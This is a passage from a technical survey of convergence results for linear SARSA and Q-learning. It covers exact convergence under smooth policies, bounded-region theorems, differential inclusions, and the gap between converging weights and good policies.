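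At a temperature of 0.01, the margin is only 0.011. The mean updates still lead back to −1.5 from nearby, but with a constant step size of 0.01, random fluctuations move the shared weight by about 0.035, enough to make the gap grow again. This fits both the chattering that Zhang and colleagues saw at that temperature and Guin and Bhatnagar's runs, in which decreasing step sizes reduced the fluctuations and the chattering disappeared.

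### What the 2026 correction changed

Theorem 2 survived the correction, but its original proof had a gap. In 2008, Melo and colleagues split the mean update differently:

A(w)w − A(w*)w* = A(w*)e + [A(w) − A(w*)]w.

They then treated the last term as if it were proportional to the error e. But that term has w as a factor, and w does not go to zero as e does. Close to the fixed point, e is tiny while w is about as long as w*, so the inequality they used does not follow.

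The 2008 proof also assumed that the largest change in A over all possible weights goes to zero with L. This fails for a softmax policy because, at any temperature, sufficiently large weights make the policy almost greedy, so the largest possible change in A stays about the same. In the corrected proof, the change in A multiplies w*, whose length is at most ρ, and only has to be small in proportion to the distance from w*.

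Melo and colleagues repaired the assumptions as well. The original theorem asked for a policy that was both epsilon-greedy and Lipschitz continuous, although an epsilon-greedy policy jumps wherever two actions tie. The new version accepts any Lipschitz policy that gives each action a minimum probability, such as epsilon-softmax. It also restricts the theorem to finitely many states and proves the supporting results in the appendix. (A separate correction concerns their theorem on Q-learning.)

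### How fast the weights converge

None of these theorems gives a convergence rate. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zou, Xu and Liang, 2019) gave the first. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the mean squared distance from w* after T steps is of order log³T/T. With a small constant step size, the weights approach a small neighbourhood of w*.

The main obstacle was that each observation depends on a policy that earlier observations have changed. Under a fixed policy, the agent's visits quickly approach their long-run frequencies, but SARSA's policy never stays fixed long enough for this to apply directly. Zou and colleagues compare the real agent with an imaginary one that stopped changing its policy a few steps earlier, so its visits approach their long-run frequencies. Because the policy changes smoothly and the steps are small, the two agents behave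 almost alike over this short period, and the difference between them can be bounded.

They also analysed versions that make B updates between policy changes. Ordinary SARSA has B = 1, and Perkins and Precup's algorithm is the limit as B grows. Under their smoothness condition, the rate is of the same order for every fixed B.

Zou and colleagues analyze an algorithm that projects the weights onto a ball of radius R after each update. The ball must contain w*, and they show that the length of w* is at most r_max divided by the strength of the pull at w*. Their proof, like the 2008 proof, multiplies the effect of a change in policy by the current weights. Projection avoids the gap in the 2008 proof by keeping the length of those weights at or below R.

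In exchange, R enters the smoothness condition. The matrix A(w*) + LΛI must be negative definite, with

Λ = n(r_max + 2R)(2 + ⌈log_κ(1/m)⌉ + 1/(1 − κ)).

Under a fixed policy, the distribution of the agent's visits is within mκᵗ of its long-run form after t steps, so the constants m and κ describe how quickly it settles. A larger ball or slower settling therefore requires a smoother policy.

### The price is a nearly uniform policy

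A temperature of 0.9 is high enough for convergence on Gordon's problem, but it lowers the average return. Even with the true values, −2 and −1, an agent would choose the better action with probability 0.73 at that temperature, compared with 0.95 under an epsilon-greedy policy. Its average return would be −1.27 instead of −1.05.

Zhang and colleagues state the problem in general. If no feature vector is longer than x_max and the weights stay in a ball of radius R, two estimates can differ by at most 2x_maxR. An epsilon-softmax policy therefore never gives any action a probability above

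ε/n + (1 − ε) / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−2x_maxR/τ)].

With two actions, ε = 0.1 and 2x_maxR/τ = 0.5, the cap is 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + 0.607) = 0.61, so the agent chooses each action at least 39% of the time, however much better the other looks. The table gives the cap for other values, with ε = 0.1.

| 2x_maxR/τ | Cap with two actions | Cap with ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
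| 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| No limit (greedy) | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The condition in Zou and colleagues' theorem keeps the policy near the top of this table. With two actions, features of length at most 1, N weights and m at least 1, Λ is greater than 12R and the pull at w* is weaker than 2/N in at least one direction, so L must be below 1/(6NR). When ε = 0.1, the difference between the two estimates, divided by τ, is then at most 0.74/N within the ball. Neither action's probability can exceed 0.58 with two weights, or 0.52 with ten.

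The problem remains without the ball, because the fixed point itself lies within distance ρ of the origin and ρ appears in λ. The simplest case for the corrected Theorem 2 has one state and two actions, each with its own weight. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the proof's constants are c = 0.0005, ρ ≈ 1,900 and λ ≈ 3,400L. The condition λ < c requires L to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which for epsilon-softmax means a temperature above two million. Action values in this problem are at most 100 in magnitude, so at the fixed point the agent chooses each action with probability 0.500 to three decimal places.

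These are worst-case constants, and the actual thresholds can be much less strict, as Gordon's problem shows. Perkins and Precup expected that convergence might be possible with Lipschitz constants much larger than their bound. They proposed starting with a steep policy and making it smoother only when a round fails to bring successive policies closer together. The designer would then not need to compute L₀, which depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent usually does not know.

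The proofs also don't guarantee that the policy at the fixed point is good. Perkins and Precup knew of no such guarantee, and Zou and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2019. In Gordon's problem, the agent at the fixed point chooses between a good action and a bad one with equal probability, and lowering the temperature does not improve that policy.

### Why exploration cannot fade away

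An obvious remedy is to start with a smooth policy and gradually make it greedy. Tabular SARSA reaches the optimal policy this way, but Melo and colleagues point out that their theorem for linear features no longer applies if the policy is made greedy.

The first problem is that as the temperature falls, the policy approaches a greedy one and L grows without limit, so λ eventually exceeds any fixed c. The second is that as ε falls towards zero, so does the minimum probability of each action, and the pull towards the fixed point can vanish too. In the one-state problem above, c = (1 − γ)ε/2, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes c ten times smaller. This happens because the agent may almost stop trying one of the actions and then learns almost nothing about it.

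Changing the policy's settings very slowly, so that the weights have time to adjust, does not solve this. Melo and colleagues consider treating SARSA as a two-timescale process with fast learning and slowly decaying exploration, but they see little hope of meeting the smoothness condition in the limit, where the policy becomes greedy.

### Larger steps under the same smoothness condition

The most recent of these results makes SARSA less sensitive to its step size. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* evaluates the current state-action pair with the weights that the update is about to produce, instead of the existing ones. The new weights then appear on both sides of the equation, but solving for them gives the ordinary SARSA update with a smaller step,

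α / (1 + α‖x(s, a)‖²).

For a feature vector of length 1, a nominal step size of α = 2 becomes an actual step size of 2/3. The actual step size cannot exceed 1, whatever the value of α, so an update cannot overshoot its target.

Let η be the strength of the pull that remains after subtracting the effect of the changing policy. The theorem for ordinary SARSA requires an initial step size α below 1/(2η). The implicit version requires 2αη/(1 + α) to be below 1, which holds for every positive α if η is at most 1/2. This is always the case when the features have length at most 1 and there are four or more weights. The analysis also improves the rate for both versions to log²T/T, removing a factor of log T, which is about 14 at a million steps.

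The assumptions about the policy are the same as those of Zou and colleagues. The weights stay in a projection ball that contains w*, and A(w*) + LΛI must be negative definite, with the same formula for Λ. Implicit updates therefore allow larger steps, but they don't allow the policy to change faster with the weights.

The experiments lie far outside these assumptions. On two grid-world tasks, Cliff Walking and Taxi, implicit SARSA performed steadily at step sizes up to 2, where ordinary SARSA deteriorated. Implicit SARSA used a softmax temperature of 0.05 and a projection radius of 5,000. By the formula for Λ, these settings make the policy more than 100,000 times too steep for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore cannot explain the results, though they are good evidence that implicit updates tolerate large steps.

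## The case for aiming at a bounded region

The proofs of exact convergence require a policy so smooth that the agent acts almost at random. If the weights only have to end up in a bounded region, the agent can follow a policy of any steepness, including an epsilon-greedy one, as long as it keeps exploring. The designer therefore does not need to know the threshold L₀. The guarantee also holds when the weights never settle. Gordon proved it for SARSA in 2000, and later work has extended it to more general algorithms and added rates.

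### Gordon's theorem

Gordon considers tasks that end with probability one under every policy. The features are linearly independent and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The agent picks an epsilon-greedy policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends.

Within an episode, SARSA is therefore linear TD learning for one policy. Apart from noise and terms of order α², an episode changes the weights by

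α(A_π w + b_π),

where A_π is negative definite. (The matrix D inside A_π now holds the expected number of visits to each pair per episode.)

There are finitely many epsilon-greedy policies, though ten states with four actions each already give about a million. The policies have different fixed points, but because there are finitely many, they all lie in a bounded region. When the weights are far enough from this region, the fixed points all lie in nearly the same direction, and updates under every policy move the weights inwards.

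Gordon shows that a large enough sphere exists without calculating its radius, but a radius follows in two lines. Let μ_π be the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of −A_π, which is −(A_π + A_πᵀ)/2. Then wᵀA_πw ≤ −μ_π‖w‖² for every w, and so

wᵀ(A_πw + b_π) ≤ −μ_π‖w‖² + ‖b_π‖‖w‖ = −μ_π‖w‖ (‖w‖ − ‖b_π‖/μ_π).

The right-hand side is negative once ‖w‖ exceeds ‖b_π‖/μ_π. The mean update therefore points inwards under every policy as soon as ‖w‖ exceeds

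C = max_π ‖b_π‖/μ_π.

(Gordon's proof uses the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix itself, which is correct only for symmetric matrices. The matrix with rows (1, 1.9) and (0, 1) has no eigenvalue other than 1, but its symmetric part has an eigenvalue of 0.05. The theorem is unaffected.)

Gordon uses the inward drift to prove convergence by tracking the squared distance from w to the ball of radius C, which is zero inside the ball. Outside the ball, the mean update reduces this squared distance. The noise variance is at most a constant times 1 + ‖w‖², and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the noise cannot keep pushing the weights out. The distance to the ball therefore goes to zero with probability one.

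The theorem requires the policy to stay fixed within an episode. With a fixed policy, a weight change early in an episode alters the later updates of that episode by an amount of order α², which is negligible. If the policy could also change, a tiny change in the weights might switch the greedy action and alter the later updates by an amount of order α. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary SARSA, which updates its policy at every step. A discounted task that never ends can be treated as one that ends at random, but the agent must still hold its policy fixed between these endings.

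### How loose the radius is

In the two-weight example, A = −I and every fixed point lies at distance √5 from the origin, so C = √5 ≈ 2.24, but the weights circulate around a diamond whose corners are at distance 1.

The bound is much looser for Gordon's own problem. With ε = 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.049 under both greedy policies and the larger ‖b‖ is 1.95, which gives C = 40. Part of this excess comes from centring the ball at the origin. The proof works for any centre u, and the same calculation gives the radius

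max_π ‖A_πu + b_π‖/μ_π.

The numerator is the length of the policy's mean update at u. If there is only one policy and u is its fixed point, the radius is zero and the weights converge to a point. With several policies, the radius depends on how much their fixed points differ.

If we centre the ball where all three of Gordon's weights equal −1.5, the radius falls from 40 to 9.2. Apart from noise, though, the weights all end up between −1.95 and −1.05, which is at most 0.78 from this centre. With ε = 0.01, the radius grows to 99, while the actual maximum distance grows only to 0.86. The formula overestimates the distance because it combines the largest difference between policies with the weakest pull, even though these concern different weights. The policies differ in the shared weight, which moves quickly. The weakest pull, given by the small eigenvalue, is on the weight for the starting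 action that the agent rarely tries, so that weight moves slowly.

Gordon considered the bound too loose to be a practical guarantee, and thought it gave little reason to believe that the learned values are useful. He valued it as a first step towards stronger results. He also noted that often only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period. The maximum then needs to cover only those policies, which could make the region much smaller.

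The theorem also holds for policies other than epsilon-greedy, because it requires only a limit on how far away the fixed points can lie and a minimum strength for the pull. Melo and colleagues' constants c and ρ provide both for any policy that gives each action a probability of at least ε/n. In the problem with one state and two actions, their convergence theorem required a temperature above two million, but beyond a radius of about 1,900 the mean update points inwards at any temperature. This guarantee is still weak, because the true action values in that problem never exceed 100 in magnitude.

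### Why the limit is an interval

Liu and colleagues put this kind of argument into a general form. Let z be a non-negative measure of the weights' size, such as ‖w‖², and suppose that after each step its expected value satisfies

z_next ≤ (1 − βT)z + ξT,

where T is the step size and β and ξ are positive constants. (They write α for β.) Gordon's inequality leads to this form. If μ is the smallest μ_π and B the largest ‖b_π‖, then

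2wᵀ(A_πw + b_π) ≤ −2μ‖w‖² + 2B‖w‖ ≤ −μ‖w‖² + B²/μ.

Leaving out terms of order T², this gives β = μ and ξ = B²/μ.

Ignore randomness for a moment and subtract ξ/β from both sides:

z_next − ξ/β ≤ (1 − βT)(z − ξ/β).

Any excess above ξ/β shrinks by the factor 1 − βT at each step, and it goes to zero because the step sizes have an infinite sum. Below ξ/β, the inequality gives only an upper limit. A sequence that stays at zero satisfies it, and so does one that moves between zero and ξ/β forever. The inequality therefore shows only that z approaches the interval from 0 to ξ/β. In Gordon's case, the upper end is (B/μ)², the square of a radius.

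The Robbins–Siegmund theorem of 1971, the usual tool for such recursions, does not apply here because it requires the terms added at each step to have a finite sum. When the only disturbance is noise around one fixed point, the added term is of order T², and the Robbins–Monro conditions make its sum finite. In linear SARSA and Q-learning, different policies have different fixed points, which adds a term of order T. This effect is of the same order as the pull toward a fixed point that opposes it, and its sum is infinite.

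### Ruling out rare, large jumps

With randomness, the Robbins–Monro conditions do not guarantee convergence to the bounded region. The earlier example with ever larger and rarer jumps satisfies the recursion exactly with T = n^(−3/4) and β = ξ = 1, because a jump of n^(1/4) with probability 1/n adds T on average. Yet z does not approach the interval from 0 to 1.

The growth condition that Liu and colleagues use to exclude such jumps is that, for some constant K,

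|z_next − z| ≤ KT(z + 1).

Their proof follows u, the amount by which z exceeds ξ/β. When u is positive, the recursion reduces z by at least βTu on average, so no push of order T remains. Squaring u and applying the growth condition gives an expected value of u² after the next step of at most

(1 − 2βT + 2K²T²)u² + 2K²(1 + ξ/β)²T².

The added term is now of order T², so the original Robbins–Siegmund theorem applies. It shows that u² converges and that the sum of Tu² is finite. Because the sum of T is infinite, u² can only converge to zero.

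In the counterexample, the mean squared jump is (1/n) · n^(1/2) = n^(−1/2). Its sum over n is infinite, while the sum of T² = n^(−3/2) is finite. Linear SARSA and Q-learning have no such jumps. With bounded rewards and features, one update changes w by at most a constant times α(‖w‖ + 1), and so changes ‖w‖² by at most a constant times α(‖w‖² + 1).

Squaring the excess is close to Gordon's use of the squared distance to a ball. Liu and colleagues go further by covering agents that change their policy at every step. They look at the weights only at the end of each block of steps. A block is long enough for the dependence between successive observations to average out, but short enough that the weights change little.

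This requires a policy under which the sensitivity of the agent's transition probabilities to the weights falls in inverse proportion to the size of the weights. An epsilon-greedy policy does not meet this condition. Neither, in general, does an epsilon-softmax policy with a fixed temperature, because it can remain equally sensitive when action values are nearly tied, however large the weights are. Gordon's theorem therefore still covers a case that the newer one does not. The condition holds if the temperature rises with ‖w‖, as in the policy Liu and colleagues use for Q-learning. They state that their results also apply to linear SARSA.

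### How fast the weights approach the region

The extended theorem also gives convergence rates for the recursion and for algorithms such as SARSA that generate their own correlated data. In the table, n counts steps of the recursion, t counts weight updates, and c is a sufficiently large constant.

| Object | Step size | Guarantee | Distance to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | c/n | Almost every run | Falls faster than n^(−r) for every r < 1/2 |
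| Recursion | c/(n + n₀) | Probability 1 − δ, at all n together | Order n^(−1/2), times powers of logarithms of n and 1/δ |
| Recursion | c/(n + n₀) | Mean of the distance to the power 2p, p ≥ 2 | Order n^(−(p−1)), times powers of log n |
| Weights | Proportional to (t + 3)^(−ν), 2/3 < ν < 1 | Almost every run | Falls faster than t^(−r) for every r < 3ν/4 − 1/2 |
| Weights | Proportional to 1/(t + 3) | Almost every run | Falls faster than exp(−ζ(ln t)^q) for every ζ < 1/2 and q < 1 |
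| Weights | c/((t + 3) ln^ν(t + 3)), 0 < ν < 1 | Probability 1 − δ, at all t together | Order exp(−(ln t)^(1−ν)/(2(1 − ν))), times powers of logarithms |

For the last schedule, Liu and colleagues also bound every moment of the distance above the second.

The guaranteed rates for the weights are slow. With ν = 0.9, the exponent r is below 0.175, so reducing the distance tenfold can take about 500,000 times as many updates. This factor falls towards 10,000 as ν approaches 1, but at ν = 1 the guarantee is weaker than any fixed power of t. The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from the use of blocks and may be unrelated to the algorithms themselves. Zhang and colleagues' earlier rate for SARSA relied on a projection ball, which these results do not need.

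All these rates describe the approach to the region. Once the weights are inside, the theorem places no limit on how they move.

### Whether a region is the best one can hope for

Liu and colleagues write that boundedness is "usually the best one can hope for" without strong assumptions about the problem, and cite work by Meyn. A proof might show only that the weights converge to a bounded region because no fixed point exists, because one exists but the weights do not approach it, or because the method of proof is too weak to show that they do. In the last case, a better proof could still establish convergence to the fixed point.

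An epsilon-greedy policy may have no fixed point, but this does not by itself prevent the weights from settling. An epsilon-softmax policy has a fixed point within distance ρ of the origin at every temperature, so some sequence of these points approaches a limit as the temperature falls to zero. At this limit, the expected update is zero for an agent that breaks ties at random in the right proportions. An epsilon-greedy agent can produce these proportions by switching rapidly between policies, even though it does not choose them.

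In Young and Sutton's example, each greedy policy's fixed point lies in the other policy's region. Suppose the agent uses one-step TD updates with ε = 0.1 and goes left whenever its estimate for B is higher than for C. By direct calculation, the mean updates near the boundary between the regions push the weights onto it and then along it, to the point where both weights equal 0.59. There, switching between the two policies makes the agent go left 71% of the time, although the right path is better. With decaying step sizes, the weights can settle at this point while the policy keeps switching.

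A fixed point that repels the weights is a more serious obstacle. In the smoothed two-weight example with k above 2, the origin is the only fixed point, and the weights spiral away from it. This example satisfies every assumption in Liu and colleagues' theorem, including the growth condition. Those assumptions alone therefore cannot guarantee convergence to a point, and in that sense Liu and colleagues' claim is correct.

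However, the two-weight example does not come from a decision process. In SARSA, A and b depend on the policy through visiting frequencies and transition probabilities, and a theorem could use this structure. The decision processes discussed so far do not show whether that would help, since it is disputed whether the weights in Gordon's problem keep moving under decaying step sizes. Oscillation under a constant step size is weaker evidence, because the noise then persists.

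Sometimes the weights do converge to a point, and the proof is clearly too weak to show it. Gordon points out that for a single fixed policy, tracking the squared distance to the fixed point proves convergence to that point, while tracking the distance to a ball proves only convergence to the ball. In the two-state example, a ball around the origin has radius 2.22, although the weight converges to exactly 2.22. In Gordon's problem with a softmax temperature above 0.9, the weights converge to −1.5, but the ball argument still gives a radius of 9.2. A boundedness theorem is therefore no evidence that the weights in a particular problem keep moving.

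### The argument from computational hardness

*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* gives a different reason for aiming at a region. It cites a result that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when the optimal action values are linear in the features, and argues that this difficulty makes convergence to a bounded set important. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

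*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with three actions, deterministic transitions and random rewards, in which the optimal values are exactly linear in d known features. The learner must find a policy whose expected total reward is within 1/8 of the best possible.

They build such tasks from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause involves three variables. Each state includes an assignment, and the agent sees an unsatisfied clause and chooses which of its variables to flip. Until it satisfies nearly all the clauses, the expected reward is exponentially small, so the agent learns almost nothing from the rewards. The formulas are chosen so that nearly all the clauses can be satisfied only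 if all of them can, so a learner that finds a good policy has shown that the formula can be satisfied.

Kane and colleagues show that the time required is at least exponential in roughly the fourth root of d or of the maximum episode length, whichever is smaller. Their proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn).

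That hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, using a deterministic algorithm. A deterministic algorithm counts as a randomized algorithm that makes no random choices, so the randomized hypothesis is also false.

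The 2023 bound can therefore no longer rest on its original assumption, but it may still be true, as Fortnow notes of the hypothesis's consequences in general. A weaker assumption would give essentially the same bound by the same argument, because the construction loses only powers of log n. This assumption is that 3-SAT with n variables and a proportional number of clauses requires time 2^(n/(log n)^k) for some constant k. The new algorithm is consistent with it, since n log log n/√log n is larger than n/log n. The algorithm also offers no practical speedup, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

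An older and weaker result survives without any new assumption. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no randomized algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum in time polynomial in d, even with two actions, unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The new 3-SAT algorithm is far slower than polynomial, so it does not affect this result. The description "NP-hard" fits the 2022 theorem better than the 2023 one. (The 2022 paper also contains a stronger bound, slightly below d^(log d), which depended on the randomized hypothesis and has lost its premise as well.)

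Both papers concern the time needed to find a nearly optimal policy, so neither shows that weights cannot converge. SARSA with a smooth enough policy converges to a fixed point at a known rate, which is consistent with the hardness results because the policy at that point may be poor. Even convergence to an optimal policy would be possible if it took long enough, since the number of states in these tasks can grow exponentially with a power of d. Unless NP = RP, no algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time on all such tasks, whether its weights settle at a point or keep moving inside a region.

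## The case that the policy matters more than the weights

Exact convergence and convergence to a region both describe the weights, but an agent's reward depends on its policy. In an open question from 1999, quoted by Gopalan and Thoppe, Sutton wrote that the weights of linear SARSA have no fixed point on average, yet "they seem to chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy". He asked for a theory of how the weights behave, and asked what guarantees are possible for the quality of the resulting policies.

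Most later theory addresses the first half. Sutton wrote in the *RL FAQ* in 2001 that Gordon had shown SARSA to be stable, but that "only the weakest of error bounds has been shown". A later note in the FAQ says that Perkins and Precup may have resolved the question. Their theorem, however, does not guarantee a good policy either. When Zhang and colleagues compared five convergence results in 2023, they listed whether the weights approach a point or a region, how often the policy changes, how smooth it must be and whether there is a convergence rate, but included no column for how well the policies perform.

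Bounding the length of the weight vector does not exclude any greedy policy, because the greedy regions are cones and even a tiny ball around the origin contains weights for every greedy policy the features can produce. A region with a different shape or centre may exclude some policies, but someone then has to check which ones remain.

### Replacing the differential equation

The differential equation in Melo and colleagues' proof, dw/dt = A(w)w + b(w), suits a smooth policy. Under an epsilon-greedy policy, the right-hand side is discontinuous in w, and the equation may have no solution. For example, the single weight that moves back and forth across zero converges to zero when the step sizes decay, but the mean update there is −1 or +1, depending on how the agent breaks ties, so the constant w = 0 does not satisfy the equation.

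Gopalan and Thoppe instead use a differential inclusion, dw/dt ∈ h(w), where h(w) is the set of permitted directions. Inside a greedy region, this set contains only the usual mean update. On a boundary, it contains the mean updates of all the adjoining regions and every weighted average of them. For the single weight at zero, the set is the interval from −1 to +1, which includes 0, so the weight can stay at zero.

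The inclusion also determines how the weights slide along a boundary, as they do during the descent in Gordon's problem. Suppose the mean update u on one side moves the weights across the boundary at speed p, and the mean update v on the other side moves them back at speed q. The weights then stay near the boundary and follow the average

λu + (1 − λ)v, with λ = q/(p + q),

in which the movements across the boundary cancel. What remains is movement along it, and λ is the share of the time that the agent spends with the first policy. If the weights slide to a place where u and v point in exactly opposite directions, the average is zero. The weights stop there, but the policy keeps switching.

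An attractor is a point or set that draws in all weights that start close enough to it. If a greedy region contains its own landmark, that landmark is an attractor. Sliding can create other attractors on the boundaries between regions. A single problem can therefore have several attractors, and this construction does not favour those with good policies.

The main theorem is that the weights stay bounded with probability one if the matrix A is negative definite for every greedy policy. They then converge to a set that the inclusion allows. SARSA always meets this condition, but Q-learning may not. The theorem covers idealised versions of both algorithms, which draw each state independently from the current policy's long-run visit frequencies instead of following one continuous run.

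### One problem with three outcomes

One of Gopalan and Thoppe's examples has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05.

| State and action | Chance that state 1 comes next | Reward | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 0.380 | −0.031 | (1.919, 0.112) |
| State 1, action 2 | 0.124 | 0.785 | (2.581, −0.659) |
| State 2, action 1 | 0.786 | −0.282 | (1.912, 1.679) |
| State 2, action 2 | 0.426 | −0.418 | (1.560, −0.168) |

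The first feature of each state-action pair is its optimal action value, so the weights (1, 0) represent the optimal values exactly. Any failure to learn these values is therefore not due to the features' inability to represent them.

Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN) on this problem three times. DQN is a form of Q-learning that trains on a buffer of stored steps and computes its targets with an older copy of the weights. All three runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run ended at the optimal policy and another at a worse one. In the third, the policy kept switching between two other policies.

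The inclusion for Q-learning has one attractor for each outcome. The table gives the attractors' positions and the true values of the greedy policies without exploration, calculated directly from the numbers above.

| Resting point of the weights | Greedy action in states 1 and 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 2.58 | 1.91 |
| (0.23, −0.59) | 2 and 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 |
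| (−1.07, 0.20), first policy | 1 and 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 |
| (−1.07, 0.20), second policy | 1 and 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 |

At (0.23, −0.59), the agent estimates the value of action 1 in state 2 at −0.56 and that of action 2 at 0.46. It therefore chooses action 2, although action 1 is better. Only 1.7% of its updates concern action 1 in that state, so its estimate for that action depends mostly on data about other state-action pairs, and the mistake persists.

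The attractor at (−1.07, 0.20) lies on the boundary between two policies' regions, because each policy has its landmark in the other's region. The mean updates on the two sides, (0.150, −0.248) and (−0.018, 0.029), point in opposite directions and cancel if the agent follows the first policy 11% of the time and the second 89% of the time. These are the two worst of the four deterministic policies, and the second is the worst.

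At a fourth point, an average of updates is zero, but the updates on both sides lead away from it, so noise eventually moves the weights off it. Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that these four are the only candidates. The same calculation for SARSA gives three corresponding attractors at slightly different weights.

In this problem A is negative definite for all four policies, so the weights stay bounded. At each attractor they also converge to a single point, even where the policy keeps switching. A theorem guaranteeing that the weights converge would hold for all three outcomes, although the value from state 1 ranges from 2.58 to below −1.

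In another example, Q-learning has only one attractor, and the weights reach it from any start. Neither the weights nor the policy chatters in the long run, but the greedy policy at the attractor is the worst of the four policies. It is worth −4.36 from state 1 and −1.86 from state 2, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best one.

The analysis answers the first half of Sutton's question fairly completely for problems small enough to work through, although it can still leave more than one possibility open, as Gordon's problem shows. The number of greedy policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, so listing the attractors of a large problem this way is infeasible. The answer to the second half is no, because chattering need not occur near a good policy.

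Q-learning with a table instead of features does not have this difficulty. Gopalan and Thoppe show that in the tabular case every permitted average of updates reduces the largest error in the estimates, so the optimal values are the only attractor. They suggest looking for algorithms with function approximation that have a similar measure of progress.

### Accurate values and the worst policy

The low estimate for a rarely tried action has the same cause as the oscillation in Young and Sutton's two-path problem. Young and Sutton show two further consequences by changing only the true values of D and E. The shared weights stay the same, and the right path still earns 2 and the left path 0.

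| Version | True values of D and E | Estimates of B and C after always going left | Estimates of B and C after always going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | The policy switches for ever |
| Two fixed points | −1 and −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | The starting policy decides |
| Worst case | −1 and 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | The agent always ends up going left |

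In the worst case, an agent that goes right with probability ρ learns the estimates 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C. Left therefore looks better by exactly 1, whatever ρ is. Yet the features can represent the optimal policy and the correct value of every state it visits.

Even a smooth policy that is certain to converge exactly can earn a low return. With complete evaluation, ε = 0.1 and temperature τ, an epsilon-softmax policy goes right with probability 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(1/τ)) after the first round, regardless of its earlier behaviour. This is the only fixed point at each temperature. The average return there is 0.58 at τ = 1 and falls to 0.10 as τ approaches zero and the policy becomes greedier. An epsilon-greedy policy that favoured the right path would earn 1.90.

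Young and Sutton tested whether algorithms that change the policy more gradually avoid these outcomes. They ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which store the policy separately from the value estimates, 30 times on each version. One actor-critic method learned its values from complete returns, and the other from one-step TD updates.

On the oscillating version, both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two paths, while Q-learning kept switching. On the version with two fixed points, different runs of all three algorithms reached different policies, and some runs with TD updates seemed to reach neither fixed point. In the worst case, all three consistently ended with the inferior policy. Q-learning moved towards the better path at first, but its return dropped suddenly as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

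Young and Sutton also trained DQN with small neural networks on similar problems. With four hidden units, it eventually performed well on every version. With two, the network could not represent all the state values separately. On the oscillating version, the policy then kept switching and the return fell. In the worst case, 23 of the 30 runs ended with the inferior policy and the other 7 oscillated. But on the version with two fixed points, every run eventually found the better policy, although many first approached the worse one. Young and Sutton do not know whether this escape is typical of DQN. These experiments show that the problem can extend beyond linear features and that more capacity can remove it.

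Policy-gradient methods that learn only from complete returns follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return, so the best policy they can represent is always a fixed point. They can still stop at a local optimum, and their gradient estimates are noisier than those that use a learned value function. Reducing this noise is a major reason to learn one.

### What settling on one policy buys

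There is a classical result in which convergence improves the guarantee on performance, but it concerns convergence of the policy. Approximate policy iteration alternates between estimating the values of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. Suppose that the estimate for every state is within δ of the true value. Bertsekas gives two bounds in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

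- If the policies keep changing, they eventually fall short of the optimal value by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)².
- If the policies converge, the final policy falls short by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ).

The better bound has a short proof. Suppose a policy is greedy with respect to its own value estimates. The estimates may overestimate the value of the next state by δ after one action and underestimate it by δ after another, so a comparison of the two actions can be wrong by up to 2γδ. Changing the action for a single step therefore improves on the policy by at most 2γδ. An optimal policy can gain at most that much on every step, so its total discounted gain is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ).

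If the policies keep changing, each round closes at least a fraction 1 − γ of the gap to the optimal value, but errors can widen the gap by as much as 2γδ/(1 − γ). The two effects balance when the gap is 2γδ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bounds are 18 and 1.8. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even the worst policy falls short by at most 10. A bound of 18 is therefore uninformative, but a bound of 1.8 excludes bad policies. The weaker bound falls below 10 only when δ is less than 0.056, whereas the stronger one does so when δ is less than 0.56.

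The better bound requires the policy to converge, but the policy can keep switching even when the weights converge to a point on a boundary, as at (−1.07, 0.20) above. SARSA also changes each policy before fully evaluating it, so neither bound applies to it directly.

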